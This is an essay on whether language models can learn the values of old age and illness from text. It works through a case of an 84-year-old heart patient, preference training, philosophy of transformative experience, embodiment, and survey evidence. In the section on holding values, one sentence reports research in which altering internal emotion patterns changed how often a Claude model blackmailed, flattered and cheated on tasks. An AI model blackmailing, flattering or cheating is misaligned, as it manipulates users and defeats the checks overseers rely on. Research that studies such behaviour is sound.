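# Can language models learn from text the values people acquire by living through a human life?

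## What is being asked, and how models get values from text

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of writing and use those patterns to compose answers. People ask these models about work, money, illness and family, and many of these questions have no purely factual answer. A reply to "should I have this operation?" favours some things over others, openly or not, and researchers call what a model tends to favour its values. People get their values partly from what they read and hear and partly from what happens to them. What they care about shifts as they work, raise children, fall ill, bury friends and grow old. A model has no childhood, body or old age. The question is whether a program that learns from text, and from people's ratings of its answers, misses preferences that people acquire by living.

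In an invented case, a woman of 84 with heart failure lives alone, and her doctors offer her a major operation. If it goes well she may gain two or three years, but there is a fair chance that she will leave hospital too weak to manage at home and spend those years in a nursing home. A nurse has used the Outcome Prioritization Tool with her to find out what she most wants from treatment. *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making* (Hanewinkel, van der Wal-Huisman and colleagues, 2025) lists the tool's four outcomes as living longer, staying independent, having less pain and having fewer other complaints. She ranked independence first and living longer third. That evening she describes the diagnosis and the operation to a chatbot and asks what she should do, without mentioning the ranking.

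Other 84-year-olds with the same diagnosis would put living longer first, so the chatbot can't rely on "old people want independence." Geriatricians have the same difficulty. In *Use of the Patient-Identified Top Health Priority in Care Decision-making*, Davenport, Ouellet and Tinetti (2021) note how much older patients' goals differ, and their own approach, Patient Priorities Care, begins by asking each patient about their goals.

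### The life course

Her ranking reflects her life course, which is the sequence of ages, roles, events and bodily changes that a person passes through in a particular historical time. Ageing is the part shared by everyone who lives long enough. As people age, they have less time ahead of them, and they lose some roles, such as colleague or parent of small children, and take on others. Illness may come at any age and may change someone's priorities quickly. Bodily changes, such as a weaker grip, poorer hearing or trouble with stairs, are usually slower. People adjust their habits, and often their wishes, as their bodies change, and researchers call this adaptation.

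Generational position is different because it depends on when a person was born. Someone who is 84 in late 2026 was born around 1942 and came of age in the early 1960s. If she dreads nursing homes, the reason may be her age, what the homes were like when she visited her grandparents in them, or last month's news. Researchers call these age, cohort and period effects, and separating them is hard. A language model's training data can also include both a letter that an 84-year-old wrote in 1990 and one that an 84-year-old wrote this year. The writers were born 36 years apart, so a model that learns from both letters what "people of 84" want has blended two generations.

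### From text to an answer

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers collect billions of texts by many authors and have the model repeatedly guess the next word. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026), a guess that resembles the real continuation strengthens the network connections that produced it, and a poor guess weakens them.

Pretraining does not require the model to adopt any one writer's values. To predict a widower's memoir, a hospital leaflet and a forum argument about care-home fees, the model has to learn what each writer is likely to want. It can therefore learn from a great deal of what old and sick people have written about their lives. But its training text has the same gaps as any archive. People with advanced dementia write little. Doctors, carers and adult children write much of what exists about the very frail, and they write it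 from their own perspective. People also leave out some wishes because they seem too obvious to write down. The writers' ages matter too, but that is a question for survey comparisons.

A pretrained model will continue a text in any of these voices. To turn it into an assistant, developers next train it on pairs of a request and a good answer, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed several models through their training, and in those runs this step did most to settle which stance a model took on contested topics, so whoever supplies the example answers has a large influence. One of the example sets came from real conversations with an older chatbot that tended to give neutral replies, and the models trained on it tended to do the same. A model with this tendency would probably give the woman of 84 a list of pros and cons, including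 two more years and the loss of her home, and advise her to talk to her doctor.

Then comes preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that raters prefer. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In the classic version, developers use these picks to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

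P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any gap into a probability, and a gap of zero gives one half. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that score well. A penalty, whose strength they set with a number β, limits how far the model drifts from where it started.

The preferences of a minority can disappear during this training without anyone deciding to exclude them. Suppose ten raters compare an answer that leans towards the operation with one that leans towards staying at home, and seven prefer the first. The reward model fits these choices best with a score gap of ln(7/3), about 0.85. It can't record who the other three raters were, though they might have been the only ones over 75. The effect of the gap on the main model depends on β. If the two answers started out equally likely, training that reaches its optimum sets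 the odds of the first answer at (7/3)^(1/β). With β at 1, the model leans towards the operation 70% of the time, just as the raters did. With β at 0.5 it does so 84% of the time, and with β at 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time.

Overshoot also happens in practice. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers from two groups, mixed in fixed proportions. On questions covered in training, the models sided with the larger group more often than its share of the data would imply, though much less so when they reasoned before answering. Liu and colleagues compared groups that differed in political party, education or religion, but not age, so it is still unknown whether models would underrepresent old people's answers in the same way, and by how much.

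Ratings would have two further limits even if every rater were 84. First, a rater can only choose between the answers on offer. If both are written on the assumption that the aim is to live longer, choosing between them can't teach the model to value independence. This is a practical worry because Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard rating data often express nearly the same values.

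The other limit is that a rating records a choice without its reason. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) make this objection to preference data in general in *Full-Stack Alignment*. An ordering can show that someone ranks health high, but not that they do so to be there for their children. They imagine an assistant that asks a user with a health question what they mean by health, and learns that they mean "vitality and joy" and not "longevity optimization". People can also value independence for different reasons. In *Healthcare needs and priorities of older people living with heart failure*, a participating doctor connected it with dignity, a carer with self-respect, and one patient with giving his spouse confidence. These reasons can lead to different advice. A man who mainly wants to spare his wife may accept a nursing home sooner than a man who cannot bear to have strangers wash him.

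Some developers now use written principles alongside the ratings, or in place of some of them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents one public framework of this kind. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) present another, for Anthropic's Claude models. They want the model to respect users' right to decide matters within their own lives, and also to give weight to users' long-term flourishing. For training, Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible answers. Anthropic has also trained models on machine-written documents about the principles and on stories of AIs behaving well, both in the style of ordinary pretraining text.

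For the woman of 84, autonomy and flourishing agree if flourishing means living as she likes, but they may conflict if it means living longer. Askell and colleagues leave such conflicts to the model's judgment, which on a question like hers has to draw on what the model learned in earlier training. When a model ranks answers in place of a human rater, the ranking adds no new testimony about old age. The people who draft the principles or comment on them can still add some.

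A model can also get values from text after training has ended, when a user states them in conversation. The woman can tell the chatbot that she would rather have one year at home than three in an institution, and this may improve the answer a good deal. But the model learns nothing lasting because, as Heylighen points out, the connections in a finished model stay frozen, and her words only join the record of the conversation that shapes its replies to her. The next patient starts again from the default answer, the one a model gives when nobody has told it whose view to take.

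### Knowing, weighting and holding

People who ask whether a model "has" or "understands" the values of old age tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the model knows such a value, meaning that it can predict what a person or group prefers. The second is whether it weights the value, meaning that it gives the preference due influence on an answer without being asked to. The third is whether it holds the value, meaning that the value motivates the model itself, as pain motivates a person to stop the pain.

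Knowing is the easiest to test. A researcher can give the model the woman's age, her illness and a few facts about her life, ask it for her ranking, and compare its answer with hers. Researchers can do this on a larger scale with surveys and with discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between invented options. Hanewinkel and colleagues gave each participant six pairs of treatments that differed in length of life, independence, pain, memory complaints and cost to society. A statistician can work out from many such choices how much of one thing people will give up for another. Researchers can also give a model the same pairs and tell it to answer as a woman of 84, which makes it a simulated respondent. But a model could correctly predict what proportion of a thousand patients would choose each option and still be wrong about this particular woman.

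Weighting concerns how the model responds when she asks her question without including her ranking. A model that predicts the ranking correctly when asked may respond with three paragraphs about survival rates, or it may ask her early on what she would least like to lose. Evidence on weighting comes from comparisons of default answers with the views of different age groups, from audits that change only the patient's age or health in a question, and from training studies such as that of Liu and colleagues. Much of the technical literature on "model values" also concerns weighting. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, define a model's value on a topic as the average share of its replies that support, oppose or stay neutral. This definition covers only the model's replies, not what, if anything, motivates them.

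The hardest part of the definition of weighting is deciding what "due" means. Liu and colleagues treat equal agreement with two groups as neutral, which is at least defensible for a question of public policy. That standard fits badly when the decision concerns one woman's own body, because her view should count for nearly everything, and the views of other people her age are useful mainly as a first guess until she gives her own. So if a model's answers are closer to those of young people than to those of old people, they are skewed, but how much harm the skew does depends on whether the model asks the person it is advising what she thinks.

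The evidence on whether a model can hold values is mostly argument. Heylighen argues that values began with organisms that must keep themselves alive, and for which some things are therefore good and others bad. A model does not have to maintain itself, so on this view it has "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values", however well it imitates human judgments. Askell and colleagues use "genuinely held" for values that a model has understood, examined and endorsed, and that stay firm under pressure. A model might meet that standard but not Heylighen's. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of whether it holds values, because training on human conversation would teach it to write like someone who fears the nursing home whether or not anything in it resembles fear.

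The woman may not need an adviser who holds her values. Her surgeon may be 38 and have no fear of losing a home, yet still advise her well after listening to her. Her 86-year-old neighbour dreads nursing homes as much as she does, and might therefore assume that everyone does and misjudge a friend who would take the extra years. The dispute is over whether there are limits to how well someone can understand values they don't hold. If some preferences can be understood only by those who feel them, a model that cannot hold them will also predict them badly, at least in unfamiliar cases, and more text will not fix the problem. If there are no such preferences, a model with no stake of its own could learn to advise her as well as the surgeon does.

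## Theoretical arguments that some values must be lived

A surgeon of 38 can listen carefully to a patient of 84 and still, on one view, miss part of what she wants, because she came to want it by growing old. If that is right, a language model is worse placed than the surgeon, since it has only other people's words to go on. People who hold this view seldom spell out the whole argument. Assembled from its usual parts, it runs like this:

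1. People acquire some values only by going through certain experiences.
2. Nobody can put into words what they acquire in this way.
3. A language model learns only from words.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn these values.

The conclusion follows only if "values" means the same thing in every line of the argument, and its meaning can easily shift. For example, a woman who has just had her first child has a new feeling, a new order of priorities in which the child's health comes before her career, and a new urge that gets her out of bed at three in the morning. The feeling may be impossible to describe, but the order of priorities is easy to state. A model that can predict that order knows her values in the sense that matters for most advice, but to hold them it would need something like the urge.

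### Experiences that change what people want

The philosopher Paul (2015) makes the best-known case for the opening premise in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like before having it, and personally transformative if it changes the person, for instance by replacing their core preferences. Someone who tries Vegemite, a salty Australian yeast spread, for the first time learns what it tastes like but keeps the same priorities. She argues that having a first child is transformative in both ways for most people.

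Paul wants to know whether anyone can choose such an experience rationally. In standard decision theory, a person compares acts by their expected value:

EV(act) = Σ p(outcome, given the act) × v(outcome)

Here p is the probability of each outcome and v is its value to the person choosing. Couples who are thinking about having a child usually ask what it would be like for them, so v has to be the value of an experience they have never had. She argues that they have no rational way to assign that value. Decision rules that work without probabilities don't help, because they still require the values. A diner in a Midwestern restaurant who has eaten steak and bad fish before can play safe by ordering the steak, but she has no such safe choice between marmalade and Vegemite if she has never tasted anything like Vegemite. Even if she knows it might be "disgusting", she would also need to know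 how disgusting.

By this reasoning, the 84-year-old woman is not an authority on nursing homes either, because she has visited them but never lived in one, and has never been too weak to wash herself. Her dread is partly a prediction, and healthy people are often bad at predicting what life with an illness would be like. Residents know what living in a nursing home is like, and some have written about it. An adviser who has read widely might therefore understand daily life there better than she does, though she is still the better judge of how much she minds the prospect.

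Paul also allows that people without children can learn something about parenthood. She objects to people choosing by imagining their own future, but she is willing to discuss whether parents as a group are better off. In the surveys available in 2015, parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with life than other people, though one study found fathers more satisfied. She calls the evidence mixed. Someone without children can run such a survey or read its results, but the surveys could not tell a particular person in advance whether she would be one of the happy parents. Paul suspects that further research can only partly solve this problem, because people would need self-knowledge that they can't have beforehand. This suspicion is the part of her case that poses the greatest difficulty for a language model, but she mentions it only in a footnote and does not argue for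 it.

Paul has since begun to collect her own evidence. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which she and a colleague, Xie, survey expectant parents before and after the birth to see whether they feel they have learned something profound that they could not have learned otherwise. If most of them do, that will support the claim that the experience taught them, but it will not show whether someone who had read a thousand parents' diaries could have predicted these parents' new priorities. To test that, researchers would have to ask such a reader for predictions before the birth and check them afterwards.

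The word "only" is also too strong for much of what changes in later life. A man of 30 already values independence, and would say so, but he has never had to choose between it and living longer. By 84, he may put independence first. In a case like this, ageing has reordered values that he already had and that his younger friends share. An outsider has to learn the new order, which is easier than learning about an unfamiliar good.

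### What Mary lacks

People who argue that nobody can put such values into words usually rely on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Most people think she learns something when she goes outside and sees red for the first time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, which traces forty years of debate about the thought experiment, cites a survey in which 82% of respondents answered that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded in 1982 that some facts are not physical, and philosophers still argue about that. The question of values depends more on what kind of thing Mary was missing than on whether Jackson's conclusion is right.

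David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that she was missing no fact, and that what she gains is abilities, such as being able to imagine red and to recognise it. Critics have found counterexamples, such as Earl Conee's case of someone who can't picture colours but surely knows what green is like while staring at a green object. The ability reply may therefore be wrong about consciousness, but it is still helpful here, because one of the abilities Lewis listed in 1983 was predicting one's own behaviour by imaginative experiment. A man who has been badly breathless can picture two flights of stairs with a friend's party at the top, and notice that he would rather stay at home. Someone who has never been breathless has to infer that preference from what breathless people have said and done.

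In 1958, Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian with no compassion or piety watching people commemorate an armistice. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that the Martian could predict everything the mourners do and say. It would know their values completely without holding any of them, and it would still lack the empathy that comes from having had such feelings. Because Feigl assumed this predictive ability, his example isn't evidence that anyone could acquire it by reading. But the example does show that lacking a feeling is different from mispredicting the people who have it, so inferring the second from the first requires a further argument.

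Paul allows that Jackson's Mary, with a complete science, might know which beliefs and desires seeing red would cause. She also imagines a perfect physical duplicate of a would-be parent, who has the child first and reports back. From the report, the original could learn what value to put on parenthood, though probably not what it is like. Paul dismisses both cases as irrelevant to ordinary people, who have neither a complete science nor a duplicate. Still, the duplicate can convey the value of an experience in words without conveying how it feels, which the second premise rules out if "value" means a ranking. Ten thousand accounts of old age won't include one of a perfect duplicate of the woman of 84 either, but they describe many people who partly resemble her, and their usefulness to a reader depends on how close the closest resemblances are.

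### Taking other people's word for it

Lewis had never tasted Vegemite and thought that no lesson, however thorough, could teach him what it was like. Yet Cath (2019), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, points out that people buy books such as *What It Is Like to Go to War*, apparently hoping to learn what an experience is like by reading about it. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, traces the puzzle to two claims that both seem true: people must have had an experience to know what it is like, and knowing what it is like means knowing the answer to a question. The claims seem to conflict because people can usually write answers down. Faulkner (2022), in *Communicating your point of view*, tries to explain why many philosophers still doubt that people can learn what an experience is like from someone else's account, and why reading someone's birth story arguably leaves the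 reader ignorant of what giving birth is like.

A reader may be able to make a decision about an experience without knowing what it is like. Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that a woman can decide rationally about motherhood by relying on what others tell her about its value, even if she can't imagine it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) also reject Paul's claim that people cannot estimate the value of such an experience in advance, in *Expecting the Unexpected*.

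Testimony can mislead, though. Harman points out that parents are glad their children exist, and can reasonably be glad even if having children made their own lives worse. When asked whether parenthood was worth it, they may report this gladness. Something similar probably happens in old age. A man who moved into a nursing home two years ago has had to come to terms with living there, which may affect what he writes about it. Patients who died soon after a risky operation wrote nothing about whether they regretted it. A model that learns from such accounts will pick up their bias, as will a human reader.

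Some philosophers are much more hopeful, and treat the idea that people know their own experiences best as a reason to trust what they say. *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege* (Chamberlain, 2024) describes David Borman's argument that others should believe people who say things like "that's demeaning to me". If a patient writes that she finds it humiliating when strangers wash her, a 25-year-old nurse can take her word for it and arrange something else. The nurse has learned what the patient prefers and roughly how strongly, without having felt the humiliation, and a language model could learn the same from her message.

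Paul has a different worry about relying on others. She imagines Anne, who has always expected motherhood to make her miserable but has a child anyway because, according to the statistics, she will be better off. The choice seems bizarre because Anne's own view plays no part in it. But this worry concerns how people run their own lives. An adviser's job is to predict and inform, and Anne's adviser can tell her the statistics and then ask what she makes of them. The worry applies again if Anne lets any adviser decide for her.

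People's unawareness of their own values is a better reason than indescribable feelings to doubt that words carry everything. Heylighen holds that people are unaware of most of the values they act on, and so can't state them. An old man may not realise that he has stopped visiting a friend because of the step at the front door. Heylighen nevertheless expects models to absorb many unstated values, because a writer's values influence which words come next. The old man's diary, for instance, might mention visits only to houses with level entrances. Heylighen's own example is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is", which a model will almost certainly complete with a condemnation. That is an easy case because nearly everyone who writes about the subject agrees, whereas the right ending for "At my age I would rather have" depends on who is speaking.

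People often advise well on lives they have not led, as cardiologists with healthy hearts do every day, but their own bodily experience helps them. Lewis noted that hearing that Vegemite tastes a bit like Marmite is useful only to someone who has tasted Marmite. In Conee's example, Martha has never seen cherry red, but she can picture it when she hears that it lies midway between burgundy and fire red, because she has seen both. Similarly, the surgeon of 38 has been exhausted and in pain, has perhaps spent a week in a hospital bed, and can use those experiences to imagine others. A model has no such experiences to start from. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) similarly argues that people learn the word "red" from red things, and notes that students who try to define it get stuck.

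The case of the psychologist Knut Nordby seems to count against this reply. He saw no colours, so he had no experience of colour to start from, yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he was a specialist in colour vision, though such expertise is not the same as knowing which colours people will like. A model also has far more accounts of illness to draw on than any surgeon could read. Experiments on how much text conveys about the body can test whether that quantity makes up for having no experience to start from.

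### A body with something to lose

Many language models now train on images, sound and video as well as text. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the important gap is still internal embodiment. This means keeping track of one's own inner state, such as hunger or temperature. Robotics researchers have concentrated instead on external embodiment, which is perceiving and acting in the world. Kadambi and colleagues argue that signals from inside the body are more than another input alongside sound and vision. An organism dies if its temperature or blood sugar leaves a narrow range, so these signals matter to it from the start.

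The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, one of the co-authors, had earlier developed this idea with Kingson Man in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps itself within those limits. In Damasio's account, a creature registers through feelings whether this process is going well or badly, so a creature that nothing could harm would have nothing to feel. Man and Damasio therefore proposed machines that have vulnerable bodies and regulate their own condition. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, the psychologist Zare (2026) explains that this proposal is attractive because some states would then matter to the machine itself, in a way that goals set from outside do not.

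Heylighen doubts that a robot body would be enough. Sensors and limbs could help a model connect words with things, but ordinary robots are mostly hard, inert material and need only electricity. A robot with a flat battery works again once someone charges it, whereas an animal that runs out of energy dies. An organism constantly rebuilds itself from food and air, and its cells and hormones respond to anything that threatens this process. Its values act as shortcuts in this process. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry doesn't have to find out whether it was poisonous.

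Zare would accept something less than living tissue. A battery or a computing budget that really runs out might be enough, provided that the system cannot ignore it and that running low changes what the system attends to and does. A line in the prompt saying that the battery is low would not normally count, because the model can ignore it and a later line can contradict it.

These writers disagree about which machines could feel, but the answer may make little difference to the woman of 84. Even if engineers build the vulnerable robot and it does mind being damaged, it will have the needs of a new machine. It will never have been widowed or visited a grandparent in a nursing home in the 1950s, and, like her surgeon, it will never have been 84. If she wants an adviser who has lived a life like hers, the adviser would need much more than a body.

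Kadambi and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that models need internal embodiment to generalise as people do and to treat people well. They show that leading models in October 2025 could not recognise a human figure from dots at its joints when the picture was tilted by 20 degrees. But they concede that more training and better designs will probably fix such failures, so this is weak evidence that a model needs anything like hunger. They also cite a more relevant experiment on simpler learning agents, which helped one another only when the researchers had linked their internal states so that one agent's need affected the other. Such a link may well be one way to give a machine a motive for helping, but the experiment does not show whether the machine needs that motive to work out what a frail person would want. The tests that Kadambi and colleagues propose, such as keeping a simulated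 energy level stable while doing another task, would not show this either.

### Rewards over a lifetime

Some AI safety researchers reach a related position by asking how brains learn. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes divides the brain into regions that learn nearly everything during life, such as the cortex, and regions with innate circuits, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate circuits produce pain, hunger and some basic social reactions. They also send out the rewards that the rest of the brain uses to learn what to pursue.

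Quintin Pope and Alex Turner describe how values might develop from this in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). A baby happens to taste juice, an innate circuit responds with a reward, and the reward strengthens whatever the brain was doing just before. After enough repetitions, the child has a lasting tendency to go for juice when it is nearby. Pope and Turner call such a tendency a shard, and they think adult values are large collections of shards, each activated in situations like those that formed it.

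If they are right, living with heart failure changes people's values through repeated experience. For most of her life, the woman could climb the stairs to her bedroom without stopping. Now she has to sit down on the landing, frightened, and each climb teaches her a little more about where she wants to live. A model's training contains nothing like this experience, so whatever values it has grew from a different history.

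But how someone acquired a value is separate from what the value is. A nurse can learn that a patient dreads the bedpan without having acquired that dread in the same way, and anyone can learn from a few letters that a grandmother likes her family to phone on Sundays. The people who wrote a model's training text did have innate circuits, many of them had bad hearts and steep stairs, and their histories shaped what they wrote.

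The origin of a value matters more when a case is new. Suppose the woman's doctors offer her a new kind of implant with a battery pack that she would have to wear day and night, and nobody her age has written about living with one. She can put on the pack and find out within an hour how much it bothers her. The model has to extrapolate from what people have written about oxygen tanks and catheters. It may do this well, since those people had bodies much like hers, but it can check its guess only by asking her. The argument from lived experience is most persuasive in cases like this, and it supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the fourth line, that a model may get the value right in familiar cases and wrong in unfamiliar ones.

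### What it would take to hold a value

An adviser could predict all this correctly and not care about any of it. Zare asks what caring would require, and begins with evidence that models are not simply without emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent concepts of emotions. Altering these patterns changed how often the model blackmailed, flattered and cheated on tasks. But Zare cautions that human writing is full of connections among fear, anger and shame, and a model could learn them by predicting that writing, without ever being afraid. A model can also represent the fear of a character in a story.

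Zare thinks that such states can become the model's own, and form a character, only if the system has stakes, which a draining battery might provide. It also needs a past that changes how it evaluates new events, and a sense of itself, conscious or not, that connects the stakes and the past. Stored records of old conversations are not enough if the system only looks things up in them. A grieving widow who refuses to leave the house where her husband died, for example, is doing more than retrieving a fact about the house.

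Zare does not require a system to discover its values for itself. It can be taught them, as people often are, as long as they then guide it steadily, including when nobody is there to approve. This contradicts the idea that a value has to grow out of one's own experience to be real. But a system with something at stake, a remembered past and a sense of self would have something rather like a life. Zare argues that having something at stake is necessary, but acknowledges not having demonstrated it. The standard that Askell and colleagues set for Claude's values requires that they guide it steadily, but not that it have anything at stake.

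Researchers can test for steadiness without deciding whether a model feels anything. Zare suggests temporarily disturbing a model's internal state, then checking whether the model recovers in situations that contain no reminder of the original instructions. Researchers would compare it with a model that behaves the same way in ordinary tests, but only because a prompt tells it to. Kovač and colleagues (2024), whom Zare cites, found that the values models expressed became less stable as conversations grew longer. If current models still do this, a chatbot that takes the woman's wish to stay at home seriously in its first reply may give it less weight by the fortieth.

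## Survey and panel evidence on how values change with age

Arguments about lived experience depend on the assumption that growing old changes what people want. If the change is small, a model that has learned mainly from younger writers misses little. Surveys can measure how much 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds differ, but it is much harder to find out how much of the difference comes from having lived 50 years longer. The same difficulty arises for a model that learns from text.

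### How far apart the age groups are

For economic preferences, the broadest evidence is the Global Preference Survey. The polling company Gallup surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries in 2012, and Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) report the results in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. To measure willingness to take risks, interviewers asked people to imagine choosing between a sure sum of money and an even chance of a fixed prize or nothing. They then raised the sure sum for anyone who chose the gamble and lowered it for anyone who refused. After five rounds, they knew roughly what the gamble was worth to that person. Falk and colleagues combined this figure with people's own ratings of how willing they were to take risks. They measured patience similarly, with choices between money today and more money in 12 months. For altruism, they asked, among other things, how much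 of an unexpected 1,000 euros people would donate.

Falk and colleagues then fitted a curve to each preference across ages, holding country, sex and self-rated maths skill constant. The table below uses those curves to compare 70-year-olds with 20-year-olds. It shows the gap between their average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individuals vary, and how much the two groups overlap, assuming each group's scores follow a bell curve with that same standard deviation.

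| Preference | People of 70 compared with people of 20 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks | 0.58 lower | 77% |
| Willingness to punish unfairness or take revenge | 0.38 lower | 85% |
| Patience | 0.29 lower | 88% |
| Trust in other people's intentions | 0.20 higher | 92% |
| Altruism | no difference | nearly 100% |

The age gap in risk taking is more than three times the gap between men and women. Even so, if a researcher picked one person of each age at random, the 70-year-old would be the bigger risk taker about one time in three.

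The real gaps are probably somewhat larger, because people's inconsistent answers make the age groups look more alike than they are. Falk and colleagues report that when people answer one of these questions twice, their answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. If the whole risk measure were that unreliable, the true gap would be closer to 0.8 standard deviations and the overlap closer to 70%.

The figure for patience combines countries with different patterns. In the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, patience rises into middle age and then falls, whereas elsewhere it falls throughout adult life. It may also matter that the patience score is based mainly on choices about money, and less on people's own ratings of how willing they are to wait for a benefit. For *Older Age Is Associated With Temporal Discounting of Time Use*, Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen (2023) studied 120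 people aged 22 to 96 in a laboratory. Older participants discounted a delayed reward more heavily than younger ones did when it was a way of spending their time, but not when it was money. A man of 80 might be willing to wait a year for a bond to mature but not for a holiday with his grandchildren.

Psychologists often study values with a questionnaire by Shalom Schwartz, in which people read short descriptions of imaginary people and say how similar they are to each. The World Values Survey, which researchers have also given to language models, borrowed the description of a person who wants adventure and an exciting life. Mata, Josef and Hertwig, cited by Falk and colleagues, found that people identify with this person less as they get older. In Schwartz's own analyses of European surveys, older people gave more weight to tradition and conformity and less to stimulation and pleasure, and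 the correlations with age were roughly 0.3 in size. A correlation of that size means that age accounts for about 9% of the variation between people, and that the older of two randomly chosen people cares more about tradition about 60% of the time.

An adviser who knows only that a stranger is 84 should therefore shift their first guess about the stranger's values slightly towards caution and tradition, and expect to be wrong often. But these findings are averages over very general questions, and age may matter more for narrower ones, such as whom people want to spend an afternoon with.

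### Less time ahead

Socioemotional selectivity theory, set out by the psychologist Laura Carstensen and two colleagues in *Taking time seriously* (1999), explains part of the difference between age groups by how much time people think they have left. It divides social goals into gaining knowledge and managing emotion. People who expect a long future put knowledge first, so they explore and meet strangers who may prove interesting or useful, while people who see little time ahead put emotional goals first and prefer the company of those they already love. Age matters in this theory because older people usually have less time left.

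To test it, researchers have to vary how much time people expect to have left independently of their age. Fung, Carstensen and Lutz did so in *Influence of time on social preferences* (1999), with participants in the United States and Hong Kong. Ordinarily, older people preferred familiar company and younger people did not. The preference disappeared when older people imagined a much longer future, and it appeared in younger people when they imagined that time was short. Fung and colleagues also used Hong Kong's return to China in 1997 as a natural test, because they regarded it as a kind of ending for the people who lived there. Social preferences in the city differed before and after the handover.

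In *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, Jiang and Carstensen (2023) asked Americans whom they would choose to chat with online if they had half an hour free: a close relative they had not seen recently, a new acquaintance with whom they had much in common, or the author of a book they had read. In two surveys early in the pandemic, in spring 2020, 66% and 65% of adults under 36 chose the relative, compared with 77% and 72% of those aged 60 or over. Neither difference was statistically significant. In two more surveys in 2021, after vaccines became available, the shares were 58% and 51% in the younger group and 73% and 71% in the older group, and both differences were significant.

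Jiang and Carstensen conclude that the age difference disappeared at the peak of the pandemic and later returned, but their percentages support only a weaker claim. Pooling the two surveys in each period gives a gap between young and old of about 8 points in 2020 and 18 points in 2021, and a simple test of whether the gap grew falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p is about 0.08). Nearly all the change was in young people's choices. But in April 2020 many young people had been unable to visit their families for weeks, and they may have chosen a relative because they missed their family rather than because they were thinking about death.

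Other evidence fits the theory poorly. Older adults tend to notice and remember pleasant images more, and unpleasant ones less, than young adults do. According to the theory, this "positivity effect" arises because older adults have a shorter future. Kennedy and Mather (2026), in *About time?*, tried to produce it in young adults. Some participants answered questions about their plans as if they had six more months of good health, others as if they would live to 120, and a control group answered questions unrelated to their future. They then watched pictures flash past at ten a second and reported which way a rotated landscape was facing. A strongly emotional picture just before the landscape makes people miss it, and in earlier studies pleasant pictures distracted older adults more than young adults. Across three experiments with 926 participants in total, imagining a short future made little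 difference. When Kennedy and Mather added a memory test, the pattern was the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Speed may explain the failure, since the shift in priorities may need some deliberate thought, which a picture lasting a tenth of a second doesn't allow. In *Limited time horizons lead to the positivity effect in attention* (2024), Zsoldos and Hot gave people half a second to look at the pictures before measuring their attention. They found the effect, though their participants did not report more positive emotions. *Time perspective and social preference in older and younger adults* (2016) also suggests that the shift takes mental effort. In its two small experiments, thinking of time as limited made people favour close companions, except when they were already tired from exercising self-control.

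Many studies measure people's sense of time left with a short questionnaire, with items such as "Most of my life lies ahead of me." In *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, Chu and Carstensen (2022) also acknowledge that in several of these studies, people who saw less time ahead were no happier and no more drawn to positive things, and that some were less happy. In *Time Horizons Versus Time Savoring*, Matteson, Chu and Carstensen (2022) propose a new scale for how precious people find their time. Scores on this scale rise with age, but the correlation among 1,384 adults was only 0.23. The theory therefore has decent support from studies of whom people choose to spend time with, and weaker support from studies of attention or mood.

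The choices of company are the most relevant evidence on whether some values can only be learned by living. A 20-year-old who imagines for a few minutes that her time is short, and then picks her aunt over an interesting stranger, makes the same choice as older people. If imagining is enough to produce this preference, people probably don't have to be old to understand it, and a model could learn from text that people with little time left favour those they love. The theory also implies that a model should consider how long people think they have left, and not just their age. The woman of 84 with heart failure may have two years or ten, and which of these she expects should affect her priorities more than her age does.

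### Growing up in a particular time

Two people with equally little time left may still want different things because they grew up in different decades. The sociologist Glen Elder began studying this in the 1960s, using records of about 400 Californians whom researchers in Berkeley had followed for 30 years. He noticed that many families' fortunes had changed sharply during the Great Depression. In *Life Course Studies*, Elder and Giele (2009) explain the four principles that grew out of his work. People live in a particular historical time and place. The effect of an event depends on its timing, meaning a person's age when it happens. People's lives are linked, so what happens to one person affects others. And people have agency, meaning they make choices within the limits of their situation.

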